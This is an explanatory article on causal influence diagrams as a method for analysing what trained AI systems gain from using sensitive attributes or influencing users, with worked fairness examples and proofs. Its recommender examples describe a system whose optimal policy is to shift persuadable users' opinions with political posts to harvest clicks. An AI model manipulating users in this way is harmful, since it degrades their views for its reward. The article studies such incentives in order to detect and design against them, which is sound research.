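# Influence diagrams as a tool for analysing the safety and fairness of AI systems

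## What is an influence diagram, and how does it describe an AI system?

An influence diagram is a picture of a decision problem. Formally, it is a directed graph without cycles, which means that its nodes are joined by arrows and no route along the arrows leads back to its starting point. It has three types of node. A chance node represents something the decision-maker does not choose, such as the weather or a patient's blood pressure. A decision node represents a choice, and a utility node represents a number the decision-maker wants to maximise. Decision analysts have drawn these diagrams for about fifty years, mostly to help people choose well. Since 2019, a group of researchers, many of them at the AI company DeepMind, has used them to work out what a trained AI system could gain, given its objective, from actions such as using a person's race or shifting a person's opinions.

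*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a machine learning system that recommends a calorie intake to a user, aiming to make the user as fit as possible. Calorie intake is the decision node and fitness is the utility node. The best intake depends on how physically active the user is, but the system has no measure of activity, only a step count from a fitness tracker. Activity and step count are chance nodes. Arrows run from activity to step count, from activity to fitness and from calorie intake to fitness.

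One more arrow runs from step count into calorie intake. An arrow into a decision node is called an information link, and it shows what the decision-maker knows when choosing. There is no information link from activity, so the system has to make its recommendation without that information.

A policy is a rule that gives a decision for each observation. Here it would assign a calorie figure to every possible step count, perhaps choosing at random between two figures that seem equally good. The policy and all the other probabilities together determine the expected utility, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility. There can be several optimal policies, and some of the incentive definitions depend on what they all have in common.

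### From advising people to predicting systems

As Howard and Matheson recall in *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (2005), influence diagrams date from the mid-1970s and replaced decision trees, which were awkward to handle. A decision tree has a branch for every choice and every outcome, so its size multiplies with each variable. A full tree for ten yes-or-no variables in sequence has 1,024 end points, whereas an influence diagram needs only ten nodes for them. The founding paper is Howard and Matheson's *Influence Diagrams* (1984, reprinted 2005). Horvitz notes in *From the Guest Editor* (2005), his introduction to the journal issue that reprinted it, that people who wanted to read the original had to track down a 1981 technical report. He also explains that the diagrams appealed because computers could take over the bookkeeping, while clients with no mathematical training could still read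 the picture and question it.

In that tradition, the decision-maker is the analyst's client. The analyst asks what the client can choose, what they believe and what they want, then solves the diagram to advise them. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, instead analyse a machine learning system from the outside. The system is the decision-maker, and the solution predicts what it will do if training succeeds. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) accordingly classes this line of work as descriptive.

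The mathematics is largely the same whether an influence diagram is used to advise a client or to forecast an AI system's behaviour, but the conditions for trusting the answer differ. Advice can be sound as long as the diagram matches the client's beliefs and wishes. A forecast is reliable only if the diagram matches the environment in which the system operates and training produces a near-optimal policy.

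Translating a machine learning problem into an influence diagram is fairly mechanical. The system's output, whether a prediction or an action, is the decision. Each input feature is a node with an information link into that decision. The utility is the training objective, or the negative of the loss if the system is trained to minimise one. Training is then a search for a good policy. The utility node represents what the training process rewards, which may differ from what the designers want.

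The method does not depend on the kind of system. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) contains a diagram of a coding agent built on a large language model. The agent receives a script and either runs it or refuses, and this decision affects how helpful and how safe the agent is. In *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* (2021), a plain-language account, Everitt, Carey and colleagues write that any such diagram has to specify the agent's decisions, its objectives, the causal relationships in its environment and the limits on its information.

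Most of the basic theory concerns diagrams with a single decision node. That sounds restrictive, but it covers a good deal of machine learning:

- In supervised learning, the system receives an input and makes a prediction, which the training process scores against a known answer. Each prediction is one decision.
- In a contextual bandit problem, the system sees some context, picks one of several actions and collects a reward for the action it picked. An advertising system that chooses one banner for each visitor is a typical case.
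- A Markov decision process is the standard model of a system that acts repeatedly, where each action changes the state of the environment and so affects later rewards. Drawn action by action, it has many decision nodes. One can instead treat the choice of the whole policy as the single decision and let the actions follow from it.

Everitt and colleagues treat the policy as the decision when a human may override the system's actions. This is the natural choice because the system no longer fully controls those actions.

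### The grade predictor and the content recommender

Two diagrams from *Agent Incentives* serve as the standard examples in this literature. In the first, a hypothetical university predicts the grades of applicants in order to decide whom to admit. The decision node is the predicted grade. It has two information links, one from the applicant's gender and one from the applicant's high school. The utility node is accuracy, which depends on the predicted grade and on the grade that the student in fact goes on to achieve. Behind the actual grade lies a chain of causes:

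race → high school → quality of education → grade → accuracy

Race is not an input to the predictor. Gender is an input, but its only arrow goes to the prediction, because Everitt and colleagues assume that gender has no effect on grades in this cohort. They also assume that race affects grades only through the school. These assumptions keep the example simple, and a real admissions office might dispute any of them. The university wants a system that predicts accurately and does not treat applicants differently because of their gender or race.

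The second diagram describes a system that recommends posts to a user. The decision node is the choice of posts and the utility node is clicks. The system has a model of the user's opinions but does not observe them directly, so an arrow runs from the original user opinions to the model of user opinions, and an information link runs from the model to the choice of posts. The influenced user opinions are those the user holds after reading the posts, and they depend on the original opinions and the posts. Clicks depend on the posts and the influenced opinions. The designers want posts that suit each user's interests, not polarising material that manipulates users into clicking more predictably.

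Opinions appear twice in this diagram because the graph cannot contain a cycle. Opinions shape the posts and the posts shape opinions, so a single node for opinions would create a loop. Splitting it into a "before" node and an "after" node turns the loop into a sequence. The same method works for most feedback between a system and its users, but each round requires an extra set of nodes.

### Structural causal models

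A diagram shows which variables depend on which, but not how. For that we need a model with functions, and how much detail it needs depends on the question. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) sets out the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of questions. Questions of association are about what one variable lets us predict about another, and observational data can answer them. Questions of intervention are about what would happen if somebody changed a variable from outside, and answering them requires arrows that reflect causes. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different, given what we saw. Answering them requires the deterministic relationships that underlie the probabilities.

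A structural causal model supplies those relationships. It gives each variable in the graph a function that computes its value from its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and its own noise variable, which stands for everything the model leaves out. The noise variables are independent of one another and are the only source of randomness, so their values determine every other variable.

A structural causal influence model is the same thing with a gap in it. In *Agent Incentives* it has four components:

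- a causal influence diagram, that is, an influence diagram in which every arrow stands for a causal relation;
- a noise variable for each node;
- a function for each node except the decision;
- a probability distribution over the noise variables, under which they are independent.

The decision has no function until the agent selects a policy. The policy supplies that function, which makes the model an ordinary structural causal model, so all of Pearl's definitions apply. The decision has its own noise variable so that a policy can randomise. Everitt and colleagues credit the idea to the statistician Philip Dawid, who described an informal version in 2002 under the name "functional influence diagram".

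Their illustration is a cut-down recommender, in which posts D affect the user's opinion O, and both affect clicks U. With made-up numbers it might work as follows. The system shows either political posts (D = 1) or apolitical posts (D = 0). Four users in ten are persuadable. A noise variable N records this, with the value 1 for persuadable users and 0 for the rest. The functions are:

- O = 1, meaning that the user is politically engaged, if D = 1 and N = 1. Otherwise O = 0.
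- U = 1 if D = 0. If D = 1, then U = 5 × O.

An apolitical post gets one click from any user, while a political post gets five clicks from an engaged user and none from a disengaged one. The system observes nothing about the user, so its policy is just a choice between the two kinds of post. Apolitical posts get one click on average and political posts get 0.4 × 5 = 2, so the optimal policy is to show everybody political posts.

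### Interventions and counterfactuals

An intervention on a variable replaces its function with a constant. In Pearl's notation, do(O = 0) here means that we make the user disengaged, whatever posts they see. The posts no longer affect the user's opinion, and all the other functions stay the same. This differs from observing that O = 0. Under the optimal policy, the users we observe to be disengaged are exactly the six in ten who were not persuadable, whereas do(O = 0) makes every user disengaged, including the persuadable ones.

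A soft intervention replaces a variable's function with a different function of the same inputs. For example, we might suppose that political posts engage every reader, not only the persuadable ones. We can use soft interventions to ask what a system would gain if it could set how a variable behaves.

A counterfactual starts from an observation about a particular case. Suppose the system showed a user political posts and the user clicked five times, and we want to know how many times the user would have clicked if the posts had been apolitical. We first infer N from the clicks. Five clicks require O = 1, which requires N = 1, so this user is persuadable. We then keep N = 1, because it is the same person on the same day, and set D = 0. The functions now give O = 0 and U = 1, so the user would have clicked once.

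Counterfactuals can also be nested. For example, we can ask how many times this user would have clicked on the political posts if they had held the opinion that apolitical posts would have left them with. Under D = 0 the opinion would have been O = 0. Putting that opinion into the click function while keeping the political posts gives 5 × 0 = 0. So the same user gives five clicks in fact, one click with apolitical posts, and none with political posts but the opinion that apolitical posts would have produced. This last quantity is slightly strange, since no experiment could show a person one set of posts and give them the opinions that go with another. But it changes only the effect on clicks that passes through opinion, so it lets us distinguish precisely between a system that gains clicks by changing people's minds and one that gains them by showing people what they already like.

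### Why every arrow has to be causal

The arrows in an ordinary influence diagram need not be causal. Traditionally, a missing arrow into a chance node means that, given the variables that do have arrows into the node, the other earlier variables carry no further information about it. A variable can still affect a node without an arrow into it, as Heckerman and Shachter show in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995) with a bet on a fair coin, flipped by someone who does not know how we have bet. A diagram that leaves out the coin and has only two nodes, the bet and whether we win, needs no arrow between them, because the chance of winning is one half either way. But on any given flip, the bet determines whether we win. They conclude that an ordinary influence diagram is adequate for making decisions but not for counterfactuals.

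The term "causal influence diagram" is older than the work on AI. It comes from *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 1994), where it has a weaker meaning than in the AI work. The 1994 condition concerns how variables respond to the available decisions, and does not require the arrows among variables upstream of the decision to point from cause to effect.

That is too little for analysing AI systems, as the grade predictor shows. Reversing the arrow from race to high school gives a new diagram that, with suitable probabilities, fits every statistical pattern the original fits. The same proportion of each group attends each school, and the grades come out the same, so we could not tell the two diagrams apart from any number of admissions records. Yet they give opposite answers about whether the prediction depends on race. In the original diagram, changing an applicant's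 race would change the school and could therefore change the prediction, whereas in the reversed diagram it would change nothing else, because no arrows lead out of race. Everitt and colleagues make the point with a pair of abstract diagrams that differ in the direction of one arrow, and with another pair in which one diagram lacks an arrow between a variable and the utility it affects.

They therefore require every arrow in the diagram to be causal, both upstream and downstream of the decision. Of their four incentive concepts, only value of information, the gain from observing a variable before deciding, doesn't need this requirement. Somebody therefore has to know the causal structure. Engineers know part of it because they decide what the system observes and what it is rewarded for, but an arrow such as the one from race to high school has to be established some other way.

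### Reading independence from a graph

Much of the later theory relies on conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent if, once we know certain other variables, learning one tells us nothing more about the other. We can test for this from the graph, without any numbers, using d-separation (the "d" stands for "directional"), which checks whether each path between the two variables is open or blocked. A path here is any connected series of nodes without repeats, and it may run against the arrows as well as along them.

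Only three patterns can occur around a node in the middle of a path. For example, either a burglar or a small earthquake may set off a burglar alarm, and a security company calls the owner when the alarm rings.

In a *chain*, the arrows all point the same way, as in burglar → alarm → call. A call is evidence of a burglar. But knowing the value of the middle node blocks the chain, so an owner who is standing next to the ringing alarm learns nothing more about a burglar from the call.

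A *fork* has a common cause in the middle, as when physical activity raises both a user's step count and their fitness. A high step count suggests that a user is fit, but only because it suggests that they are active. If we already know how active they are, the step count gives us no more information about their fitness, so knowing the middle node also blocks a fork.

A *collider*, in which two arrows meet at the middle node, works the other way round. In burglar → alarm ← earthquake, the path is blocked at first because burglars and earthquakes are unrelated. Knowing the middle node opens the path. Once we know that the alarm is ringing, news of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely, because the earthquake already explains the noise. Knowing any descendant of the middle node, such as the call, also opens the path, because it is evidence about the alarm.

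One blocked node blocks the whole path. Two variables are d-separated by a set of known variables if that set blocks every path between them; otherwise they are d-connected.

The fitness tracker gives a worked case. Everitt and colleagues extend it with a rough estimate of walking distance, which the tracker computes from the step count alone. Suppose that the system receives this estimate as well as the step count. Given the step count and the recommended calorie intake, does the estimate say anything further about fitness? The most roundabout path between the two is this:

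estimate → calorie intake ← step count ← activity → fitness

Start at the estimate. The first node along the path is calorie intake, where two arrows meet, so it is a collider. We know the calorie intake, and therefore the path is open at this point. The next node is step count. Here the arrows run from activity through step count to calorie intake, which makes a chain, and we know the step count, so the path is blocked. We can stop there. (Activity, the last node before fitness, is a fork whose middle we do not know, and it would have let the path through.)

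Three paths remain. Two run from the estimate back to step count, where one continues through activity and the other goes forward through calorie intake. Step count blocks both. The third runs from the estimate directly through calorie intake to fitness, and the known calorie intake blocks it. Every path is blocked, so the estimate and fitness are d-separated. If the tracker hid the step count and showed only the estimate, the path through step count and activity would open, and the estimate would be useful.

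Verma and Pearl (1988) proved in *Causal Networks* that if two variables are d-separated, they are independent whatever the probabilities in the model. Hammond and colleagues write that d-connected variables are dependent in at least one distribution that fits the graph. But the variables may still be independent in a particular model, for instance because two effects cancel.

### What a diagram admits

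Claims about incentives are asymmetric in the same way. A diagram doesn't specify functions or probabilities, so it is compatible with many structural causal influence models. An arrow permits an effect without requiring one. In the made-up recommender, we could rewrite the click function so that every user gives political posts two clicks. The arrow from opinion to clicks could stay in the diagram even though opinion would no longer affect clicks.

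Researchers say that a diagram *admits* an incentive if at least one set of functions and probabilities that fits the diagram produces it. If the diagram does not admit an incentive, we can rule it out for every model that fits the diagram, without collecting any data. Otherwise, whether the actual system has the incentive, and how strongly, depends on the system's particular functions and probabilities.

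A graphical test is sound if, whenever it rules out an incentive, no model that fits the graph has that incentive. It is complete if, whenever it fails to rule out an incentive, at least one model that fits the graph has it. A test with both properties gives as precise an answer as the graph alone allows, and a more precise one requires further facts about the system. Everitt and colleagues prove that sound and complete tests exist for each of their four incentive concepts in diagrams with a single decision.

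## When would a system gain from knowing a sensitive attribute?

The oldest of the four incentive concepts is value of information, the gain in best achievable utility from observing a variable before deciding. Ronald Howard, who later helped to devise influence diagrams, set it out in *Information Value Theory* in 1966. To find the value of information of a variable X, we take two copies of the same model, one with an information link from X to the decision and one without, and work out an optimal policy for each:

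value of information of X = best expected utility with the link − best expected utility without it

The value of observing an attribute X is the difference between the highest expected utility the system can achieve with a link from X to its decision and the highest it can achieve without one. Adding or deleting this link doesn't change the rest of the model, because no function determines the decision until the system picks a policy. The difference is never negative, since a system that observes X can always ignore it. It measures what the system would lose without X if X is already an input, or gain from X if it is not. Everitt and colleagues (2019) call a positive difference an "observation incentive".

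X must not be a descendant of the decision. The calorie recommender cannot use a user's later fitness to make its recommendation, because the recommendation affects that fitness and an arrow from fitness back to the recommendation would create a cycle. This restriction seldom matters for attributes such as race and gender, which come before the decision.

### The graphical test

In a diagram with one decision, the test for value of information is a d-separation test. The diagram admits positive value of information for X if and only if X is d-connected to a utility node downstream of the decision, given the decision and everything else the system observes. In symbols, with D for the decision, Pa(D) for the observed variables and U(D) for the utility nodes that D can affect, the graph rules out any value when

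X ⊥ U(D) | {D} ∪ Pa(D) \ {X}

We condition on the other observations because X is useful only if it adds information to them. We condition on the decision because the system would use X to predict the result of each possible choice. We ignore utility nodes that the decision cannot affect, since information about them gives no reason to choose differently.

In the grade predictor, two paths lead from gender to accuracy:

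- gender → predicted grade → accuracy
- gender → predicted grade ← high school → quality of education → grade → accuracy

Conditioning on the prediction blocks the shorter path. It opens the longer path at the prediction, which is a collider there, but conditioning on high school blocks that path one step later. Gender therefore has no value of information in any model that fits the diagram. High school can have value of information, because its path to accuracy runs through education and grade, and the system observes neither.

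An observation is requisite unless the graph shows that it is useless for the decision. In the grade predictor, high school is requisite and gender is not. Deleting the information links from all non-requisite observations gives the minimal reduction of the diagram. For the grade predictor, this removes only the arrow from gender to the predicted grade. Earlier researchers deleted such links mainly to speed up the search for an optimal policy. Everitt and colleagues do so to identify which inputs a system has reason to use.

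The graphical test lets us safely delete several links at once. If two clocks in a room always agree, either one is useless to somebody who can see the other, but we should not cover both. The test keeps both because each depends on the true time, and so stays d-connected to anything else that depends on the time. More generally, if the graph shows each of two observations to be useless given the other, then it also shows the pair to be useless. Everitt and colleagues use this property in *Agent Incentives* to prove that there is always an optimal policy that relies only on requisite observations.

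The result holds for at least one optimal policy, but not necessarily for all of them. If two predictions are equally good for an applicant, the system could break the tie by gender without losing accuracy. The test therefore shows that the system has nothing to gain from using gender, but the system might still use it.

### What soundness and completeness add

The test is sound, meaning that if it rules a variable out, the system would not gain from knowing that variable. Suppose that X is d-separated from the relevant utility nodes. Then, for any decision and any values of the other observations, expected utility is the same whatever the value of X. A decision that is best for one value of X is therefore best for all of them, so the system can choose it without observing X. Fagiuoli and Zaffalon published a version of this result in 1998, as did Lauritzen and Nilsson in 2001.

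The test is also complete, meaning that any variable it doesn't rule out has positive value of information in at least one model that fits the diagram. If a diagram allows race to have positive value of information, the designer therefore needs either facts about the functions and probabilities or a different design.

Completeness does not follow from the corresponding fact about d-separation, that d-connected variables are dependent in at least one distribution that fits the graph. Utility can depend on X even when X is not worth knowing. For example, X might indicate whether the payoff will be a certain 0 or an even gamble between +1 and −1, which changes the distribution of utility but leaves its average at 0. Or X might add the same amount to the utility of every decision, which changes the average but not which decision is best.

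Everitt and colleagues therefore build a suitable model directly. In the simplest case, a hidden coin S lands on +1 or −1 with equal probability, X is a copy of S, and the system chooses D as +1 or −1. Utility is D × S. A system that sees X sets D = X and always gets 1, while one that does not see X can only guess and gets 0 on average.

The harder case is a path that runs through a collider. Suppose there are two hidden coins, S₀ and S₁, where X is a copy of S₀ and utility is D × S₁. The system also observes O = S₀ × S₁, which is +1 if the coins match and −1 if they differ. Neither X nor O alone helps predict S₁, because the coins are independent and a match could mean that both are +1 or both are −1. But X × O = S₀ × S₀ × S₁ = S₁, so a system with both observations always gets 1, whereas a system with only O gets 0 on average. The same construction works for a path with any number of colliders.

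Nielsen and Jensen attempted to prove this completeness result in 1999, but Everitt and colleagues point out that the 1999 criterion, read literally, would imply that knowing the high school doesn't help the grade predictor. The 1999 argument also inferred that X is worth observing from the fact that utility depends on X, which is the step that needs a proof. Two other groups independently published the result in 2020, after the 2019 preprint.

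Completeness guarantees only that a variable passing the test has value in at least one model, and that model may be as artificial as the one with the coins. It leaves open how often such a variable has value in practice. Christopher Meek showed in 1995 that d-connected variables are dependent in almost all distributions that fit the graph, and Everitt and colleagues suggest that his result could probably be adapted to incentives. It cannot carry over unchanged to value of information. Suppose that one decision has a utility of about 10 and the other about 0, and that X shifts both figures only slightly. X then never changes which decision is best, even if the probabilities are adjusted slightly. X therefore has no value in a whole range of models, even though the diagram allows it to have value.

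### Using an input and inferring a missing one

Positive value of information means different things for inputs and for variables the system does not observe. If an input has positive value of information, the system does worse without that input, so an optimal policy will use it. The step count is such an input for the calorie recommender.

If an unobserved variable has positive value of information, the system could do better with access to it. The recommender, for example, can only infer activity from the step count and would gain from a measure of it. This case matters most for fairness, because deleting a sensitive attribute from the inputs does not remove the benefit of knowing it. If the remaining inputs include proxies, the system can recover part of the deleted information. Everitt and colleagues warn that such proxies may come from correlations that nobody anticipated, and suggest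 that analysing value of information may catch the problem early.

A system may also find a way to observe the variable that the diagram leaves out. Everitt and colleagues give the examples of a poker player who peeks at an opponent's cards and a company that orders another market analysis before it decides. (Paying for information is itself a decision, and so needs a diagram with more than one.)

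### The Berkeley admissions case

In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate programmes and 35% of the women. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates*, a paper on causal mediation, recounts how a closer analysis traced this difference, which had suggested gender bias, to the choice of department. Women tended to apply to departments that admitted few people of either gender. Within departments, there was a small bias in favour of women.

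Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, a textbook treatment of the case, give the figures for the six largest departments:

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
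| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Women were admitted at a higher rate than men in four of the six departments, yet their overall admission rate was 15 percentage points lower. About half the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants.

Judea Pearl argued that the university did not discriminate, because gender affected admission only through the department that applicants chose. Everitt and colleagues note that this argument rests on an assumption about why the university considered department. If it was matching the number of students to the places available, Pearl's conclusion seems right. But a university that wanted fewer women could lower the admission rate in the departments that women preferred. The causal path from gender through department to admission would be the same in both cases, so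 the path alone is not enough to determine whether the university discriminated. Some researchers address this by labelling each causal path as fair or unfair. Everitt and colleagues instead propose looking at what the decision-maker would gain from knowing an applicant's gender.

### Two universities that admit the same people

The paper describes two hypothetical universities that see an applicant's department but not the applicant's gender. University 1 wants the right number of students in each department. University 2 secretly wants more men. Both also care about how well their students perform, but this version leaves that out and uses made-up numbers.

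Half the applicants choose department A and half choose department B. Men make up 80% of the applicants to A and 20% of the applicants to B, so they are half of all applicants. Rejecting an applicant scores 0 at either university.

University 1 has places to fill in A and too many students in B, so it scores +1 for each applicant it admits to A and −1 for each it admits to B. Its best policy is to admit everybody who applies to A and nobody who applies to B, which scores an average of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 per applicant. The value of information of gender is 0, because the score for admitting an applicant depends only on the department, which the university already knows.

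University 2 scores +1 for admitting a man and −1 for admitting a woman. An applicant to A is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, and an applicant to B is worth −0.6. The university's best policy is also to admit everybody who applies to A and nobody who applies to B, which scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 per applicant. If it knew each applicant's gender, it would admit only the men and score 0.5 per applicant, so the value of information of gender is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2.

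The admissions records would look the same at both universities, with 80% of the men and 20% of the women getting in. The diagrams differ only in the arrow into utility, which comes from department at University 1 and from gender at University 2. Knowing the department blocks every path from gender to utility at University 1, but no observation can block the direct arrow at University 2. Everitt and colleagues conclude that University 2 may be using department to infer gender, and so may be guilty of disparate treatment, the legal term for treating people differently because of a sensitive attribute.

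These results depend on what else the university can see. Suppose somebody hides the department from University 1, perhaps to make its admissions fairer. The university then earns 0, whether it admits everybody or nobody. If it learned gender, it could admit only the men, 80% of whom are applying to A, and earn 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3. Gender is now valuable as a proxy for department, even though the university has no interest in gender itself. The grade predictor behaves similarly. As Everitt and colleagues show, race has no value of information while the system sees the high school, but under the diagram it can have value once the system no longer sees the school.

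The size of the value also needs careful reading. Keep University 2's objective and vary how well department predicts gender:

| Men among applicants to A / B | Best utility from department alone | Best utility with gender too | Value of information of gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 80% / 20% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 100% / 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

University 2 would gain most from learning gender when it can't infer anything about gender from department, but it then has no means of discriminating. If it can infer gender perfectly from department, it admits every man and no woman, and learning gender would add nothing. Value of information measures only what the decision-maker would gain beyond what it can already infer, so a low value can mean that the proxies are very good. The diagram itself still admits value of information for gender in all three rows. Whether value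 of information is the right test of unfairness and whether the best decision must respond to the attribute are separate questions.

### Who knows the objective?

University 2 will not publish its objective, and a rejected applicant, or even a regulator with every admissions record, cannot tell the two universities apart because they behave identically. Everitt and colleagues accept that this limits the method, and add that labelling paths as fair or unfair has much the same difficulty, since the right label depends on the same hidden motive.

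They reply that developers of machine learning systems are better placed to apply the test, because developers know a system's training objective and inputs. If they can also draw how the sensitive attribute relates to both, they can apply the test before deploying the system. This seems right, though it helps an outsider only if the developer discloses the objective and the inputs.

The analysis also covers only incentives that come from the training objective. Suppose University 2 replaces its admissions officers with a model trained to predict their past decisions from each applicant's department. The objective is now accuracy, and gender has no value of information because the officers' decisions depended only on department. The model would still admit 80% of the men and 20% of the women. To explain that gap, an auditor would have to examine how the officers made their decisions.

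## When must the best decision respond to a sensitive attribute?

A university that knows which high school an applicant attended may gain nothing more from learning the applicant's race. Its prediction can still depend on race, because race may have affected which school the applicant attended. Value of information does not capture this dependence, since it measures only what a variable would add to the existing inputs. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) introduced the concept of a response incentive to capture it.

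### Response incentives

The definition compares the decision a system makes with the decision it would have made after an intervention. Fix a policy, and let ε stand for the values of all the noise variables, which together describe one particular case. Write D(ε) for the decision in that case and Dₓ(ε) for the decision in the same case after the intervention do(X = x). The policy responds to X if

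Dₓ(ε) ≠ D(ε) for at least one value x and one case ε

A variable X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. If even one optimal policy does not respond to X, the system's objective gives it no reason to respond. Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), extends the definition to sets of variables, so it can also be applied to race and gender together.

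The graphical test uses the minimal reduction, which is the diagram without its non-requisite information links. A diagram admits a response incentive on X if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to the decision. This means that a change in X must be able to affect an observation that is worth using. In the grade predictor, the path race → high school → predicted grade remains after the reduction, but the arrow from gender is removed, so the diagram admits a response incentive on race but not on gender.

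To prove soundness, suppose that the minimal reduction has no directed path from X to the decision. We already know that some optimal policy relies only on requisite observations. Under that policy, the decision depends only on those observations and its own noise variable. None of the observations is X or a descendant of X, since otherwise there would be a path. An intervention on X therefore leaves them all unchanged. The noise is also unchanged, because we are considering the same case. The decision thus stays the same for every x and every ε, so this optimal policy does not respond to X.

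To prove that the test is complete, Everitt and colleagues construct a model with a response incentive for any diagram that passes it. In the simplest version, utility is again D × S, where S is a hidden coin worth +1 or −1, but the system observes W = X × S, and X always equals 1. The best policy is D = W, which always scores 1. If we set X to 0, W is 0 however the coin lands, and the decision can no longer track the coin. X works like the power switch of a sensor. Observing it has no value, because it is always on, but every optimal policy responds to it, because turning it off would change the reading.

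### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed that a decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different demographic group. In the notation used here, a policy is counterfactually fair with respect to a sensitive attribute A if

P(D = d, had A been a′ | o, a) = P(D = d | o, a)

for every decision d, every alternative value a′, and every combination of observations o and attribute a that can occur. The right-hand side is the probability of decision d for a person with attribute a about whom the system observes o. The left-hand side is the probability of the same decision for the same person if their attribute had been a′. As in any counterfactual, everything downstream of the attribute may change, including what the system observes.

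Changing a person's sensitive attribute may also change what the system observes about them, so considering such a change differs from comparing two people with the same observations. If a grade predictor's only input is the high school, two applicants from the same school get the same prediction whatever their race. But if one of them had been of a different race, they might have gone to a different school and received a different prediction.

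Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if the attribute has a response incentive. One half of the proof is simple. If some optimal policy never responds to the attribute, changing the attribute never changes that policy's decisions, so the policy is counterfactually fair.

The other half has to deal with policies that randomise. Suppose two decisions are equally good for everybody, and a policy chooses between them by tossing a coin. Heads means the first decision for applicants from one school and the second for applicants from the other. If an applicant's race had been different, their school and therefore their decision might have been different, so the policy responds to race. Yet it is counterfactually fair, because each applicant has an even chance of either decision whatever their race.

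We can turn any fair optimal policy of this kind into one that does not respond to the attribute. For each set of observations, we list the decisions that the policy makes with positive probability. Because the policy is fair, changing a person's attribute does not change their list. We then put all possible decisions in a fixed order, and the new policy always makes whichever decision on the person's list comes first in that order. This policy never responds to the attribute. It is still optimal, because an optimal policy gives positive probability only to decisions that are best given what it observes. So if a fair optimal policy exists, the attribute has no response incentive.

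### Unfairness that is possible and unfairness that improves accuracy

Kusner and colleagues show that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that are not descendants of the sensitive attribute. Unfairness is therefore possible only if a directed path leads from the attribute to the decision. This condition is much weaker than a response incentive, because the path may run through an input that does not improve the decision.

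Carey and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hypothetical model that predicts car accidents from a driver's marital status and home address:

- *Age* affects how often people have accidents, but it does not affect either input. The predictions cannot be counterfactually unfair with respect to age.
- *Marital status* is an input but, by assumption, has nothing to do with accidents. A model could treat married and single drivers differently, but it would not gain any accuracy by doing so.
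- *Race* affects where people live, and the address affects how many of their accidents get recorded. A model that predicts recorded accidents has reason to use the address, so the diagram admits a response incentive on race.

A designer can delete marital status from the inputs without making the best achievable predictions worse, but deleting the address may make them worse. As long as the address remains an input, training may favour a model that is counterfactually unfair with respect to race. For Carey and colleagues, the main advantage of analysing incentives is that it lets us assess a whole way of training models before looking at any particular trained model.

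The graph can also raise a false alarm. In another car insurance example, Kusner and colleagues suppose that aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Drivers of a certain race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anybody else. If the insurer sees only the car's colour, it will charge more for red cars, and so charge drivers of that race more on average.

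Now suppose the insurer also sees the driver's race. As a simple model, let a driver's taste for red be X = A + U, where A is 1 for the race that prefers red and 0 for everybody else, and U is aggressiveness. The insurer sees X and A, so it can subtract A from X and set the price by aggressiveness alone. Changing the driver's race would change X and A by the same amount, leaving the price the same. The diagram still admits a response incentive on race, since arrows lead from race to the price, but in this model the effects cancel and the incentive is absent. If race were hidden from the insurer to prevent unfairness, the insurer could no longer subtract A, and the price would unfairly depend on race.

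### The grade predictor in numbers

Suppose the grade predictor is trained to minimise the squared difference between its prediction and a student's result, which is either pass (1) or fail (0). There are two racial groups of equal size. In group 1, 80% of applicants attended a good school, compared with 40% in group 2. The pass rate is 70% for students from good schools and 50% for students from other schools, whatever their race.

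Under squared error, the best prediction is the probability of passing given what the system observes. It is therefore 0.7 for applicants from good schools and 0.5 for everybody else. The averages for the two groups are:

- group 1: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66
- group 2: 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.58

The value of information of race is 0, because students from the same school have the same chance of passing whatever their race.

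The counterfactuals also depend on how race affects each person's school. Suppose that 40% of people would attend a good school whatever their race, 40% would do so only if they belonged to group 1, and 20% would not do so in either case. This reproduces the attendance rates of 80% and 40%. In group 2, 60% of people did not attend a good school, and two-thirds of them would have done so had they belonged to group 1. An applicant from group 2 who did not attend a good school therefore has a prediction of 0.5, but with a different race it would have been 0.7 with probability 2/3. The policy is counterfactually unfair, and since any other predictions would have a larger expected error, race has a response incentive.

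The three-way split is an assumption. Suppose instead that 20% of people would attend a good school whatever their race, 60% only if they belonged to group 1, and 20% only if they belonged to group 2. The attendance rates are still 80% and 40%, but race now affects the school, and so the prediction, for 80% of people instead of 40%. This figure is at least 40% in every split that fits the attendance rates, so race has a response incentive in all of them, but we cannot tell from the data how many people it affects. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such counterfactual assumptions are generally impossible to test, even with experiments on every variable.

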